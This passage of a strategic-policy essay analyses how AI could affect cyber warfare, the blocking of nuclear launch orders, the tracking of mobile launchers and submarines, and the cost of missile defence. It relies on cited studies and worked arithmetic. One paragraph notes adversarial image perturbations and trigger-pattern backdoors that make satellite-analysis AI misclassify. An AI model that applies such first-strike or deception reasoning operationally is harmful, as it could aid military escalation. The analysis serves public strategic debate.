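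Such attacks could still matter in a war, because armies depend on civilian railways, ports, power stations and telephone networks. An attacker that disrupted hundreds of poorly protected companies at once might slow a country's mobilisation without hacking any military computers.

### Repairing software and proving it safe

Software developers can use the same AI capabilities as attackers to find flaws in their own code. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* describes Aardvark, an AI agent that searches code for weaknesses and proposes repairs. By December 2025 it had found previously unknown flaws in open-source projects. The British government has begun to do the same with its own code. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a pilot called Project DROMOS used advanced AI to uncover hundreds of potential problems. If a flaw is repaired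 before anyone exploits it, attackers who had been keeping it secret can no longer use it.

A repair removes only one flaw, however, and others may remain nearby in the code. In formal verification, a more ambitious approach, programmers state exactly what a program must never do, such as write to memory it doesn't own, and then prove mathematically that it never will. A separate program checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it. Writing such proofs by hand is extremely slow. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system.

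AI that could write the proofs might make verification practical for far more software. A proof might show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Even an attacker with a much better AI could then find no such error in the program.

A proof covers only a chosen property under assumed conditions. It does not stop an employee from giving away a password or an administrator from leaving a system open to the internet, and the attacks the NCSC described relied on such mistakes. A proof about one small program also covers far less than a fighter aircraft's software, let alone everything that connects to it.

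### Whether a dangerous interval comes first

Hacking could become more useful for surprise attack for some years, and then much less useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws suggests a similar pattern, in which more searching for flaws helps attackers at first and defenders later. Attackers can use a new AI model on the day they get it, but defenders have to check that their repairs don't break anything. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon says the main obstacle to automated defence is organisational, not technical. He expects the threat from AI-enabled attacks to grow and says automated defence may struggle to keep up.

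Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said on 5 December 2026 that the world should prepare for "broad, complex cyber disruption", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Britain is building Cyber Shield, a national automated defence system, but techUK describes it as a five-year programme.

A single country's lead in AI hacking could be shorter than that. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best freely downloadable models matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI cautioned that this did not show whether downloadable models would also match the larger advances leading models had made since February. If they do, many states will be able to attack before most have finished repairing their networks, and it will be harder to tell who is responsible for an attack.

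Upcoming improvements in security could themselves make an attack more likely. A state with access to its rival's networks may learn that the rival will replace the vulnerable software next year. In the earlier example, *q* then rises towards 1, and the state would attack if it thought war more likely than not. I don't expect this to start many wars, if only because covert access is also valuable for spying, and a government that uses it to attack loses that source of intelligence. The prospect of losing access could still affect the timing of a war that leaders already expect.

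The safer world may also never quite arrive, because companies keep writing new code, and AI now writes much of it. Perhaps the best defenders can do is verify the systems whose failure would be catastrophic, and keep those systems few and simple.

### The "splendid first cyber strike"

In written testimony to the US Senate in March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND raised the far more extreme possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people, might produce a sudden "wonder weapon" (quoted in the Washington Times, 2025). His example was an ability to exploit enemy networks so thoroughly that it "completely disables a retaliatory cyber strike". He called this a "splendid first cyber strike", after the strategists' term for a nuclear attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate.

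Preventing even cyber retaliation would be extremely difficult. The attacker would have to disable all of the rival's hackers, including any working in other countries, and find any code they had already planted in the attacker's own networks. A few remaining hackers with uncompromised laptops could resume attacks. Mitre's example covers only cyber retaliation, so the attacker would still face the rival's nuclear weapons.

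Disabling nuclear command and control would be much more consequential. Command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications that governments use to detect nuclear attacks and order launches. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy list disabling it as one of three ways to undermine a rival's ability to retaliate, along with destroying the weapons and intercepting them in flight.

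The attacker would have to block every usable launch order until it had destroyed the forces waiting for one. Nuclear states have prepared for such an attack for decades. The United States can send orders by satellite, by several kinds of radio and from aircraft. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to send launch orders even if an attack had killed the leadership. Old equipment can also help. In 2016 the American system still used floppy disks, which Schneider thought made it less vulnerable to hackers.

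Suppose a rival has five independent channels for sending a launch order, and the attacker has a 90% chance of blocking each. The chance of blocking all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To reach 99%, the attacker would need about a 99.8% chance of blocking each one. The attacker's odds improve if several channels share a component, which an AI might be good at finding.

The attacker could not rehearse against the real network, because a trial that blocked orders would probably alert the rival, and a trial that blocked none would prove little. It could build a copy to rehearse on, but the copy's accuracy would depend on what the attacker's spies had learned. AISI made a set-up error in a network it had designed itself, and a copy of a secret foreign system would surely contain more errors. The real network may also behave differently on high alert, when officers improvise and switch to equipment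 they rarely use.

No sensible government would start a nuclear war in peacetime because it had an unreliable way to block retaliation, but in a crisis that capability could affect its decision. In the earlier game of waiting and striking, a state that stood to lose 60 units by striking first and 100 by being struck would attack if it put the probability of being struck above 60%. If it thought its hackers had an even chance of blocking retaliation, and that success would reduce its loss to 20, its expected loss from striking first would fall to 40. It would then attack if it put the probability of being struck above 40%.

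The rival can fear such a capability without knowing that it exists. If a government suspects that its orders may not get through, it can authorise officers to launch without them, or plan to launch on warning before its communications fail. Either choice makes retaliation more certain but also makes an accidental or mistaken launch more likely.

A government that finds foreign code in its command network may not be able to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. As Slayton points out, the two can look identical because they use the same techniques and differ only in intent. Some satellites and networks also serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which strategists call entanglement. A state that hacked a shared satellite network to win a conventional battle might therefore appear to be preparing a nuclear attack.

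Spying can sometimes calm a crisis. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that access to an opponent's networks may help a government understand the opponent's intentions, and the government might learn in time that no attack is coming. But an opponent that discovered the intrusion during the crisis could easily mistake it for the start of an attack.

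## Can AI find hidden nuclear forces?

An attacker that cannot block a rival's launch orders could try to destroy the weapons before launch, but it would have to know where they are. Silos and airfields stay in one place, and satellites photographed them long ago. States have therefore protected silos with concrete and steel, and kept other weapons on the move. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that far more accurate missiles and far better sensors have weakened both methods. If they are right about silos, a state's ability to retaliate depends even more on weapons its rival cannot find.

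Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. The United States has silos and bombers too, but its submarines are the hardest part of its force to find. Russia and China have both submarines and mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry and fire missiles.

Mobile missile launchers and missile submarines are hidden only part of the time. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, points out that Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrisons and send them out when tension rises. Most countries also have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. An attacker who struck without warning would therefore have far fewer hidden targets to find than one who struck during a crisis, but would be starting a nuclear war when it had the least reason to.

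### Radar satellites and mobile launchers

Satellite cameras are poor at tracking launchers because they need daylight and reasonably clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions coincide for only about 30% of hours over land. They checked a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that satellites could have photographed all four at once for only 64 hours.

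Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a satellite collects as it moves, which produces images as sharp as those from a much larger antenna. It images parked vehicles well, but moving ones blur or appear in the wrong place. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the slight frequency shift that their motion causes in the echo, so it loses them when they stop. An attacker needs both kinds, and has to work out whether the truck that parked under some trees is the same one that drove off an hour later.

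The number of satellites an attacker needs depends on how often it has to look. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites, and Fetter and Sankaran give figures for larger versions of it. In the 2021 doctoral thesis *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated whole attacks, including how the searcher's uncertainty grows between sightings.

| Large radar satellites | What they could do |
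|---|---|
| 21 | Image a given area 20–40% of the time, in enough detail to show objects a metre across |
| 50 or more | Track mobile launchers well enough to attack them, depending on conditions (MacDonald) |
| 88 | Image a given area 75% of the time, at the same level of detail |
| 300 | Image a given area 75% of the time, in enough detail to show objects 10 centimetres across |

No country has built such a system, partly because MacDonald's version would cost a few hundred billion dollars. Companies now sell much smaller radar satellites. Those made by the Finnish firm ICEYE weigh 85 kilograms and can show objects 25 centimetres across, but each covers ground about 100 times more slowly than the large satellites in the 2007 design. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

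### From a sighting to a strike

If a launcher drives at speed *v* for a time *t* after a satellite sees it, it could be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt* around the sighting. If each nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within a distance *r*, covering that circle takes at least (*vt*/*r*)² warheads. If the launcher has to stay on one road, covering the stretch it could have reached takes only *vt*/*r* warheads. The table assumes a speed of 40 kilometres an hour and a destructive radius of 3 kilometres.

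| Time from last sighting to impact | Distance the launcher could travel | Warheads needed in open country | Warheads needed on one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 5 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 45 | 7 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 178 | 14 |

These figures are close to Fetter and Sankaran's own estimates of up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road and at least several dozen for one that can use several roads or drive off-road. With a delay of 30 minutes, destroying 100 launchers in open country would take about 4,500 warheads, three times as many as the United States has deployed.

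AI could greatly shorten the time between taking an image and recognising a launcher in it. It can do little to shorten the missile's flight, which takes 20 to 40 minutes from a distant silo or submarine. The attacker could send new coordinates to missiles in flight, but the United States has not fitted its nuclear missiles with receivers because it fears an enemy would interfere with them. Existing warheads also cannot steer once they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch. Submarines close to the target or armed drones already overhead would reduce the delay, but the drones would have to survive the rival's air defences.

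Surveillance can be destabilising even if it doesn't track every launcher. If satellites show that a rival is preparing to move its launchers out of their garrisons, a state may see a last chance to destroy them there, even though the rival may be dispersing them only because it is afraid.

### What AI adds to the search

Intelligence agencies collect more images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. AI should help most here, because software can inspect every image and compare it with radio signals, past movements and reports from spies. Paul Bracken, a scholar of strategy, argued years ago that computer vision and large-scale data analysis, combined with drones, were making the hunt for mobile missiles faster and cheaper. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) predicted that the contest between those hiding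 missiles and those hunting them would be the central arms race for decades.

Launchers are hard to recognise mainly because they are rare. A large country may have a million other vehicles for each launcher. Fetter and Sankaran note that if software mistook just 0.01% of those vehicles for launchers, it could produce about 100 false targets for every real one; no arsenal is large enough to attack them all.

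Combining signals could solve the problem of false targets. Suppose radar images and radio intercepts each lead to one vehicle in 10,000 being misidentified as a launcher, and the errors are independent. Both methods will then be wrong about the same vehicle only once in 100 million. If there are a million other vehicles for every launcher, that leaves one false target per hundred launchers. But the attacker will also miss more real launchers. If each method spots 90% of them, only 81% will pass both tests. The errors also stop being independent if the rival builds decoys that look and transmit like launchers.

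A US Air Force experiment shows how misleading a system's own confidence can be. The target-recognition software had learned to find a single missile seen at a slant. When testers used a sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles, the software was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. Newer AI would probably handle a change of angle better, but it would still have no images of Russian or Chinese crews hiding from an actual nuclear attack to learn from.

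### How launchers can stay hidden

MacDonald concludes that cheap countermeasures, many already available, would defeat a radar constellation. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023), he argues that scholars underestimate how well launchers can survive because they assume that crews will operate them badly. Because satellite orbits are predictable, crews can drive in short bursts when few satellites are overhead. In the formula above, doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the number of warheads the attacker needs in open country.

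Tunnels make launchers harder to track, because a launcher that goes in at one end may come out of any exit or stay inside. Chinese military media reported in 2009 that the country's missile force had dug about 5,000 kilometres of them. Decoys and nets over roads can have a similar effect, and decoys have worked well in the past. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces made well over a thousand air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but the US Air Force's own survey later found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers.

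A real launcher can also look like an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher would look like a common articulated lorry and weigh about as much as a loaded one. Even a perfect image would not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary lorries on Soviet roads. Hiding from radio interception may be easier. AI can generate convincing false transmissions, and Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

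Jamming can blind a radar satellite while it passes overhead. Military radars on the ground already leave bright stripes across some civilian satellite images by accident. A state could also shoot satellites down, which would quickly open gaps in a constellation of 50 satellites but do little damage to a constellation of several thousand. Shooting down satellites is the most dangerous countermeasure because the victim could mistake it for the start of a larger attack.

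A state can also attack the AI that analyses the images. Researchers have found many small changes to an image, often invisible to people, that make recognition software misclassify it. A change designed to fool one system often fools others, so an adversary can develop an attack on a substitute system without access to the real one. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2020 study that defeated all 13 defences it tested. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses such threats to satellite analysis, citing research on physical camouflage that hides objects from aerial detectors and on "backdoors" that make a system fail when a chosen pattern appears in an image.

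Much of this research used older and simpler AI. Better models may be harder to fool, especially if they check several kinds of evidence. But a country hiding its nuclear forces can save its best tricks for a war, so the attacker's AI would first encounter them when a mistake would be fatal. In 1991 the American Patriot missile defence system struggled because Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused its software. Engineers made eleven software changes before it worked against them. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear rival would have no time to make such changes.

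Once a large launcher force has left its garrisons, the state hiding it has a clear advantage for now. Its government may still not feel safe, because it cannot test its camouflage against a rival's secret software. Fetter and Sankaran expect a capable state to be able to counter satellite tracking, but are unsure whether it will trust its countermeasures enough not to build more missiles.

### Listening for submarines

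Seawater blocks most radio waves and quickly absorbs light, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar detects the noise of propellers and machinery. Its range against modern submarines is secret but can evidently be very short. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI can help passive sonar pick out a faint, regular sound among ships, waves and whales. Close to a submarine, the intensity of its sound falls with the square of the distance. Software that can detect a signal four times fainter therefore doubles the range and quadruples the area that one sensor covers. Farther away, the surface and seabed confine the sound, so it fades more slowly and the gain in range can be larger. But a navy can cancel the improvement by making its submarines four times quieter, and increasing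 noise from shipping also makes them harder to detect. Sanchez examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, and found that only using AI to process passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. The sound weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so in the simplest case, doubling the range takes sixteen times as much power. A submarine can usually hear the pulse from farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, which gives it time to leave. AI can help distinguish a submarine from a rock or a shoal of fish, but it cannot change how much the sound weakens with distance.

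The other methods have even shorter ranges or work only in special conditions. Most of the figures in the table are Fetter and Sankaran's.

| Method | Approximate reach | Physical limit | What AI could improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic detection | A few hundred metres with ordinary sensors; perhaps 10 km at the theoretical limit | The field falls with the cube of distance | Removing natural magnetic variation |
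| Gravity detection | About 300 metres at best | A submarine's effect on gravity is minute | Removing background noise |
| Radar detection of surface waves | Shallow, fast submarines whose position is already roughly known | A submarine at 100 metres and 5 knots makes no detectable waves | Recognising faint wave patterns |
| Laser ranging | Usually tens of metres of water | Water absorbs and scatters light | Separating weak reflections from noise |

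Physics limits the benefit of using more sensitive magnetic sensors to find submarines. A submarine's magnetic field falls with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive has only ten times the range. Natural changes in the Earth's magnetic field are also far larger than the signals such a sensor would need to detect. AI can use other measurements to predict and subtract some of these changes, but the rest will still hide the submarine.

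### The size of the ocean

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and stay within range of Russia. A sensor with a range of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole area would take nearly 4 million of them. If AI doubled each sensor's range, watching the area would still take almost a million sensors.

Moving sensors can search the area one part at a time. An underwater drone travelling at 12 kilometres an hour, with the same 5-kilometre range, sweeps 2,880 square kilometres a day. Searching the patrol area once a day would take about 100,000 such drones, or 10,000 aircraft flying ten times as fast. A day after being found, a submarine moving at just 5 knots could be more than 200 kilometres away.

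Submarines are much easier to find if they have to pass through a narrow strait. The best-known example is the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Soviet submarines crossed on their way to the Atlantic. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accepts that sensors laid in such places could warn of passing submarines, but adds that monitoring even these places would take so many sensors that better batteries and electronics would matter as well as AI.

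Russian and Chinese submarines can avoid these gaps by staying near home, but this shrinks the area to search. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometres, so about 1,200 of the drones in the example could search it once a day, though the Chinese navy could find, jam or collect them there. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that the technologies that threaten missile submarines can also protect them from hunters. A network of seabed sensors around a patrol area may do more to expose an intruding submarine than to expose the one it guards.

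According to the Hoover Institution, the easiest way to track a submarine is to follow it from its home port. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of drones to find and follow submarines on patrol. A single drone would probably need a nuclear reactor to match a submarine's speed and endurance. Drones in a swarm could hand over the tracking from one to the next, but they would struggle to communicate because radio barely works underwater and sound carries little data. The submarine could also release decoys that imitate its noise or magnetic field.

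American programmes have worked on parts of the problem. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean collected ocean data to train AI to track submarines better than people do. In 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, finished testing a prototype of Manta Ray, a long-range underwater drone that might later help find submarines. Nobody has publicly shown that any of these systems can track a missile submarine for a whole patrol.

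### The chance of finding them all

A disarming strike has to succeed against every hidden weapon at almost the same time. The chances of finding each weapon multiply, as do the chances of blocking each channel for launch orders, so an attacker with an independent probability *p* of locating each of *n* targets finds them all with probability *pⁿ*.

| Chance of locating each target | Chance of locating all 10 submarines | Chance of locating all 100 launchers |
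|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An attacker must destroy submarines as well as find them. If it has a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines and a 95% chance of destroying each one it finds, its chance of eliminating all ten is 36%. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so one surviving submarine could destroy most of the attacker's large cities.

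In practice the outcomes will not be independent, because the attacker will use the same sensors and software to look for every submarine. In an extreme case, the software works perfectly 95% of the time and fails completely the other 5%. The attacker still has a 95% chance of locating any particular submarine, but its chance of locating all ten rises from 60% to 95%. When the software fails, all ten submarines survive, whereas with independent errors the most common failure is to miss just one.

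Correlated errors can therefore make an attack look more attractive, but they also limit how confident an attacker can reasonably be. Suppose an attacker's tracking system has a 99% chance of locating each of a rival's ten submarines, unless the rival has a secret countermeasure that defeats the whole system. If there is a 10% chance that the countermeasure exists, the chance of finding all ten submarines is about 81%. Better sensors cannot raise it above 90% unless they also defeat the countermeasure. Peacetime tracking does not reveal the countermeasure if the rival is saving it for a war.

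Imperfect tracking could still tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, as could an unreliable way of blocking launch orders. In the earlier game, striking first meant a loss of 60 and being struck meant a loss of 100, so the threshold for attacking was a 60% chance of being struck. Suppose destroying all ten submarines would reduce the attacker's loss to 10, while even one survivor would inflict the full 60. A 60% chance of destroying them all lowers the expected loss from striking to 30 and the threshold to 30%. With a 90% chance of success, the threshold would be 15%.

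### Whose forces are most exposed

Cote (2019) warns against generalising about missile submarines, because their survival depends on which country owns them and which country is hunting them. American submarines have direct access to two oceans and very quiet machinery, which give them a large advantage over Russian and Chinese hunters. Chinese submarines have a smaller advantage. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* describes the shallow, confined waters of Southeast Asia and the skill of the American and Japanese submarine fleets that would hunt them there.

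Britain's submarines are quiet too, but it has only four and normally relies on one at sea. A rival with a 95% chance of finding any given submarine would usually need to find only that one. Larger fleets are safer because a rival has to find several submarines at once, but Britain gets very little of that protection.

North Korea's position is worse. It has no proven force of missile submarines that can hide in the open ocean. Its largest missiles travel on enormous trucks that need solid roads, and the country has few such roads. American and South Korean aircraft can observe much of the country from outside its borders, although mountains hide a good deal. An attacker could also fire from nearby, which would leave the launchers less time to move. If a small state had 20 launchers and the delay was ten minutes, covering all the areas they could reach would take 100 warheads in open country,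 or 60 if each launcher stayed on a single road, and the United States could spare either number.

Tunnels and decoys give North Korea a reasonable chance of saving a few missiles. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that Russia or China might help it deceive American AI. An attacker with a 95% chance of finding each of 20 launchers would find them all only 36% of the time. Whether a few surviving missiles would deter an attack depends partly on how many the attacker expects to shoot down. Better surveillance therefore threatens small arsenals first, and their owners have the strongest reason to fear an attack, even if none comes.

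### Whether deterrence will survive

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive. A defender can respond to each improvement in tracking, often with something as simple as nets or decoys, so it does not need AI as good as its rival's. The attacker has to find and destroy every weapon at the same time and cannot rehearse. Lalwani asks whether a president would really trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. Winter-Levy says Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can hide today.

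AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* makes the opposing case without relying on any one sensor to make the ocean transparent. It accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible now but argues that AI-assisted research could make one possible by the mid-2030s. In pimpale's version, the leading country uses AI to design and produce surveillance satellites, accurate weapons and missile defences much more cheaply, and to respond to countermeasures faster than its rival can invent them. It might be able to disarm the rival within two to five years of gaining a sufficient lead in AI. It would attack in peacetime, while most launchers were in their garrisons, and its missile defences would stop whatever the surviving launchers fired.

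The two sides disagree mainly about how much time the defender will have. A country with far better AI might find a new way to detect submarines before its rival understood the danger. It would still have to build the sensors, launch or deploy them, and test them at sea, and AI can save less time on that work than on design. The rival could respond more quickly by keeping more submarines at sea or moving launchers out of garrisons, but only if it noticed the danger. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that a very sudden advance in AI could change their conclusion.

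The Cold War offers a partial test. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times very good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps. According to pimpale, it could find almost all of them. Winter-Levy says it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had more than a thousand missiles in silos. The Soviet navy built quieter submarines and kept more of them near home, but this took years, and for part of that time it may not have known how exposed its submarines were.

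AI will not necessarily make everything nuclear easier to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) worry that AI may help states hide secret bomb programmes, though they do not study deployed weapons. Their model subtracts the world's ability to detect a programme from a state's ability to conceal it, so a positive result means concealment has the advantage. The illustrative starting scores are 20 for concealment and 50 for detection, which gives −30. In the model, commercial AI steadily improves concealment, while governments improve detection in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. This imbalance may be weaker for deployed missiles and submarines, because rich militaries pay to find them as well as to hide them.

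Horowitz adds that governments often overrate a new technology at first and underrate it later. Tracking software may be most dangerous early on, when officials trust it too much and rivals believe what those officials say about it. He argues that the states most confident that they can retaliate have the least reason to take dangerous risks with AI. A state that loses that confidence might plan to launch on warning, or build more missiles and so deepen the security dilemma.

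## Could an AI lead make missile defence cheap enough to undo deterrence?

A country that struck first but missed one submarine or a few mobile launchers might still escape retaliation if it could shoot down the missiles they fired. Missile defence can therefore make a first strike more attractive, even if a full attack would overwhelm the defence.

### What a shield does for the side that strikes first

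The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors to protect its territory, and pimpale estimates that each has a 55% chance of stopping a warhead. The table compares them with a hypothetical force of 200 equally good interceptors. It assumes that the defender spreads its interceptors evenly across the incoming warheads and that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently.

| Warheads the rival fires | Average number that get past 44 interceptors | Average number that get past 200 interceptors |
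|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the whole arsenal) | 976 | 890 |
| 40 (what survives a first strike) | 17 | 0.7 |

With 200 interceptors, the defender can aim five at each of the 40 warheads, and the chance that all five miss a given warhead is less than 2%. The same interceptors make almost no difference against 1,000 warheads.

In the earlier game of waiting and striking, a state lost 60 units by striking first and 100 by being struck. A shield like this might reduce the 60 to 20 but the 100 only to 95, so the threshold for attacking would fall from 60% to about 21%. The rival also has reason to fire first, because on average it can land 890 warheads that way but fewer than one if it fires second. Kent and Thaler's finding that nationwide defences erode stability reflects the same problem.

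Decoys could spoil the attacker's calculation. If each of the 40 warheads travelled with nine convincing decoys, 200 interceptors would face 400 objects, and about 29 warheads would get through. In space, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Air resistance separates them when they re-enter the atmosphere, but that leaves less than 30 seconds to intercept the warheads, and each battery can protect only a small area.

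### Why missiles have been cheaper than interceptors

The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. AI Frontiers illustrates it with a $1 million nuclear missile and a $10 million interceptor, so the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends on missiles. Real interceptors cost even more, at nearly $30 million for the ship-launched SM-3 Block IIA and, by pimpale's figure, about $70 million for a ground-based interceptor.

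An interceptor has to find and hit a small object moving at several kilometres a second, while a missile only has to reach a stationary city. The defender must also buy extra interceptors in case some miss, and the attacker can add warheads and decoys. American planners designed the Nike Zeus system in the late 1950s to stop a few dozen Soviet missiles, but by the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had hundreds.

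A successful first strike greatly improves the cost ratio for the defender. Suppose each missile carries one warhead and the defender aims five interceptors at every warhead. Against an intact arsenal, the defender spends $50 million to stop a $1 million missile. But if the defender first destroys 96% of the arsenal, the rival has to build 25 missiles, at a cost of $25 million, for one more to survive. The ratio is then two to one, and the price of interceptors would only have to fall by a little more than half to reverse it. The defender must also pay for the weapons that destroy the other 24 missiles, which cost little if the missiles are together on a submarine in port but much more if each has its own silo.

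### How AI might reverse the ratio

Govind Pimpale, who wrote the AI Frontiers essay in June 2026 and the longer version on his blog, notes that making rockets and satellites is largely office work. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, systems integration and administration, and he does not assume any progress in robotics. Automating this work could make weapons about ten times cheaper for a country with a large lead in AI, while its rival's costs stayed the same. In his example, the interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, so building more interceptors makes economic sense.

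The example needs a much larger saving than the argument promises, because a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold fall.

| Case | Missile | Interceptor | Defender's cost per dollar of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 million | $10 million | $10 |
| Leader's costs fall tenfold | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| Leader's costs fall a hundredfold | $1 million | $100,000 | $0.10 |
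| Both sides' costs fall tenfold | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 |

Pimpale supports the estimate of a tenfold fall in costs with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, overheads such as finance and legal work take 21–22%, and production takes the remaining 31–51%. If AI eliminated all research, development and overhead costs, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. For total costs to fall to a tenth, production would also have to become three to five times cheaper.

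AI may lower some production costs, since these include engineers' time and parts whose prices reflect the suppliers' own research. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. But a small company developing new rockets spends unusually heavily on research, and a country buying interceptors in bulk would save proportionally less. Suppose an interceptor costs $10 billion to develop and $1 million to build. If a country buys 100, free research would cut the price of each from $101 million to $1 million. If it buys 100,000, the price would fall only from $1.1 million to $1 million. A shield against a major nuclear power needs large numbers of interceptors, so most of the savings would have to come from factories and materials.

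Testing and construction would also take time. Pimpale accepts that research eventually has to wait for experiments, and that mass production may depend on practical knowledge that AI lacks. He allows three to five years to build the shield. Interceptors need flight tests against realistic targets, but the rival can keep its best decoys secret until a war.

The weakest assumption is that only the leader's costs fall. The longer version on pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. With a lead that short, China would have the same savings long before the United States finished a shield, and the ratio would return to ten to one. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow as AI speeds up AI research and governments guard their secrets more closely. Russia might be more exposed, because he expects it to rely on freely available models several years behind the best. But it has already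 paid for its existing missiles, and simple decoys do not require advanced AI.

### Interceptors in orbit

Interceptors on satellites could hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released its warheads and decoys. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a September 2026 study by Stein, Lewis and Lair for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, estimates how many satellites this would take.

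At any given moment, most satellites in a low-orbit constellation are too far from a launch site to intercept a missile while it is burning. If a missile burns for 100 seconds and the defence takes 30 seconds to detect it, identify it and release an interceptor, the interceptor has 70 seconds to reach it. At 4 kilometres a second, it can travel 280 kilometres. To protect against launches from North Korea, the satellites must cover a band around the Earth of about 347 million square kilometres. About one in 1,400 will be within 280 kilometres of the launch site, so stopping four missiles takes about 5,600 satellites. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, including Hami, China's densest field of missile silos.

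| Launch site | Missiles | Satellites needed if missiles burn for 190 seconds | Satellites needed if missiles burn for 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean base | 4 | 1,100 | 5,600 |
| Hami silo field | 110 | 27,000 | 130,000 |

Starlink, the largest satellite constellation, has about 10,500 satellites. The table's figures allow for only one shot at each missile, and a second shot would double the number of satellites needed. At $1.3 million per interceptor, a low price that Stein and colleagues chose to favour the defence, the 27,000 satellites would cost about $35 billion, excluding launch costs. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so the owner would have to replace a fifth of them every year.

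The constellation can be much smaller if it only has to intercept missiles late. Stein and colleagues estimate that about $4 billion would pay for two shots at each new Sarmat missile at Russia's largest silo field. They put upkeep at $115 million a year, but their rule of replacing a fifth of the constellation each year implies about $800 million. This smaller constellation would let most of the warheads through, because a Sarmat will probably carry about ten and could release nine before an interceptor arrived.

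A rival can make space interceptors less useful by building missiles that finish burning sooner. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a 100-second burn would make a missile only about 5% heavier. The defender would need roughly five times as many satellites against a 100-second burn as against a 190-second one, so even if the price of each satellite fell tenfold, the total cost would only halve. AI might help the defence by identifying launches faster. Releasing interceptors after 15 seconds instead of 30 would cut the number needed against 100-second missiles by about a third, but it would leave no time for anyone to check whether a rocket was carrying a bomb or a weather instrument.

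Attacking the satellites is another option. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small missiles fired from the ground could destroy undefended interceptor satellites at a fortieth of the satellites' cost. Even if the satellites became ten times cheaper, the attacker would still have a four-to-one cost advantage. Stein and colleagues caution that the anti-satellite missiles Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than the study assumed. Either country could also dazzle the satellites' sensors with lasers, draw off interceptors with cheap unarmed rockets or set off a nuclear weapon in orbit.

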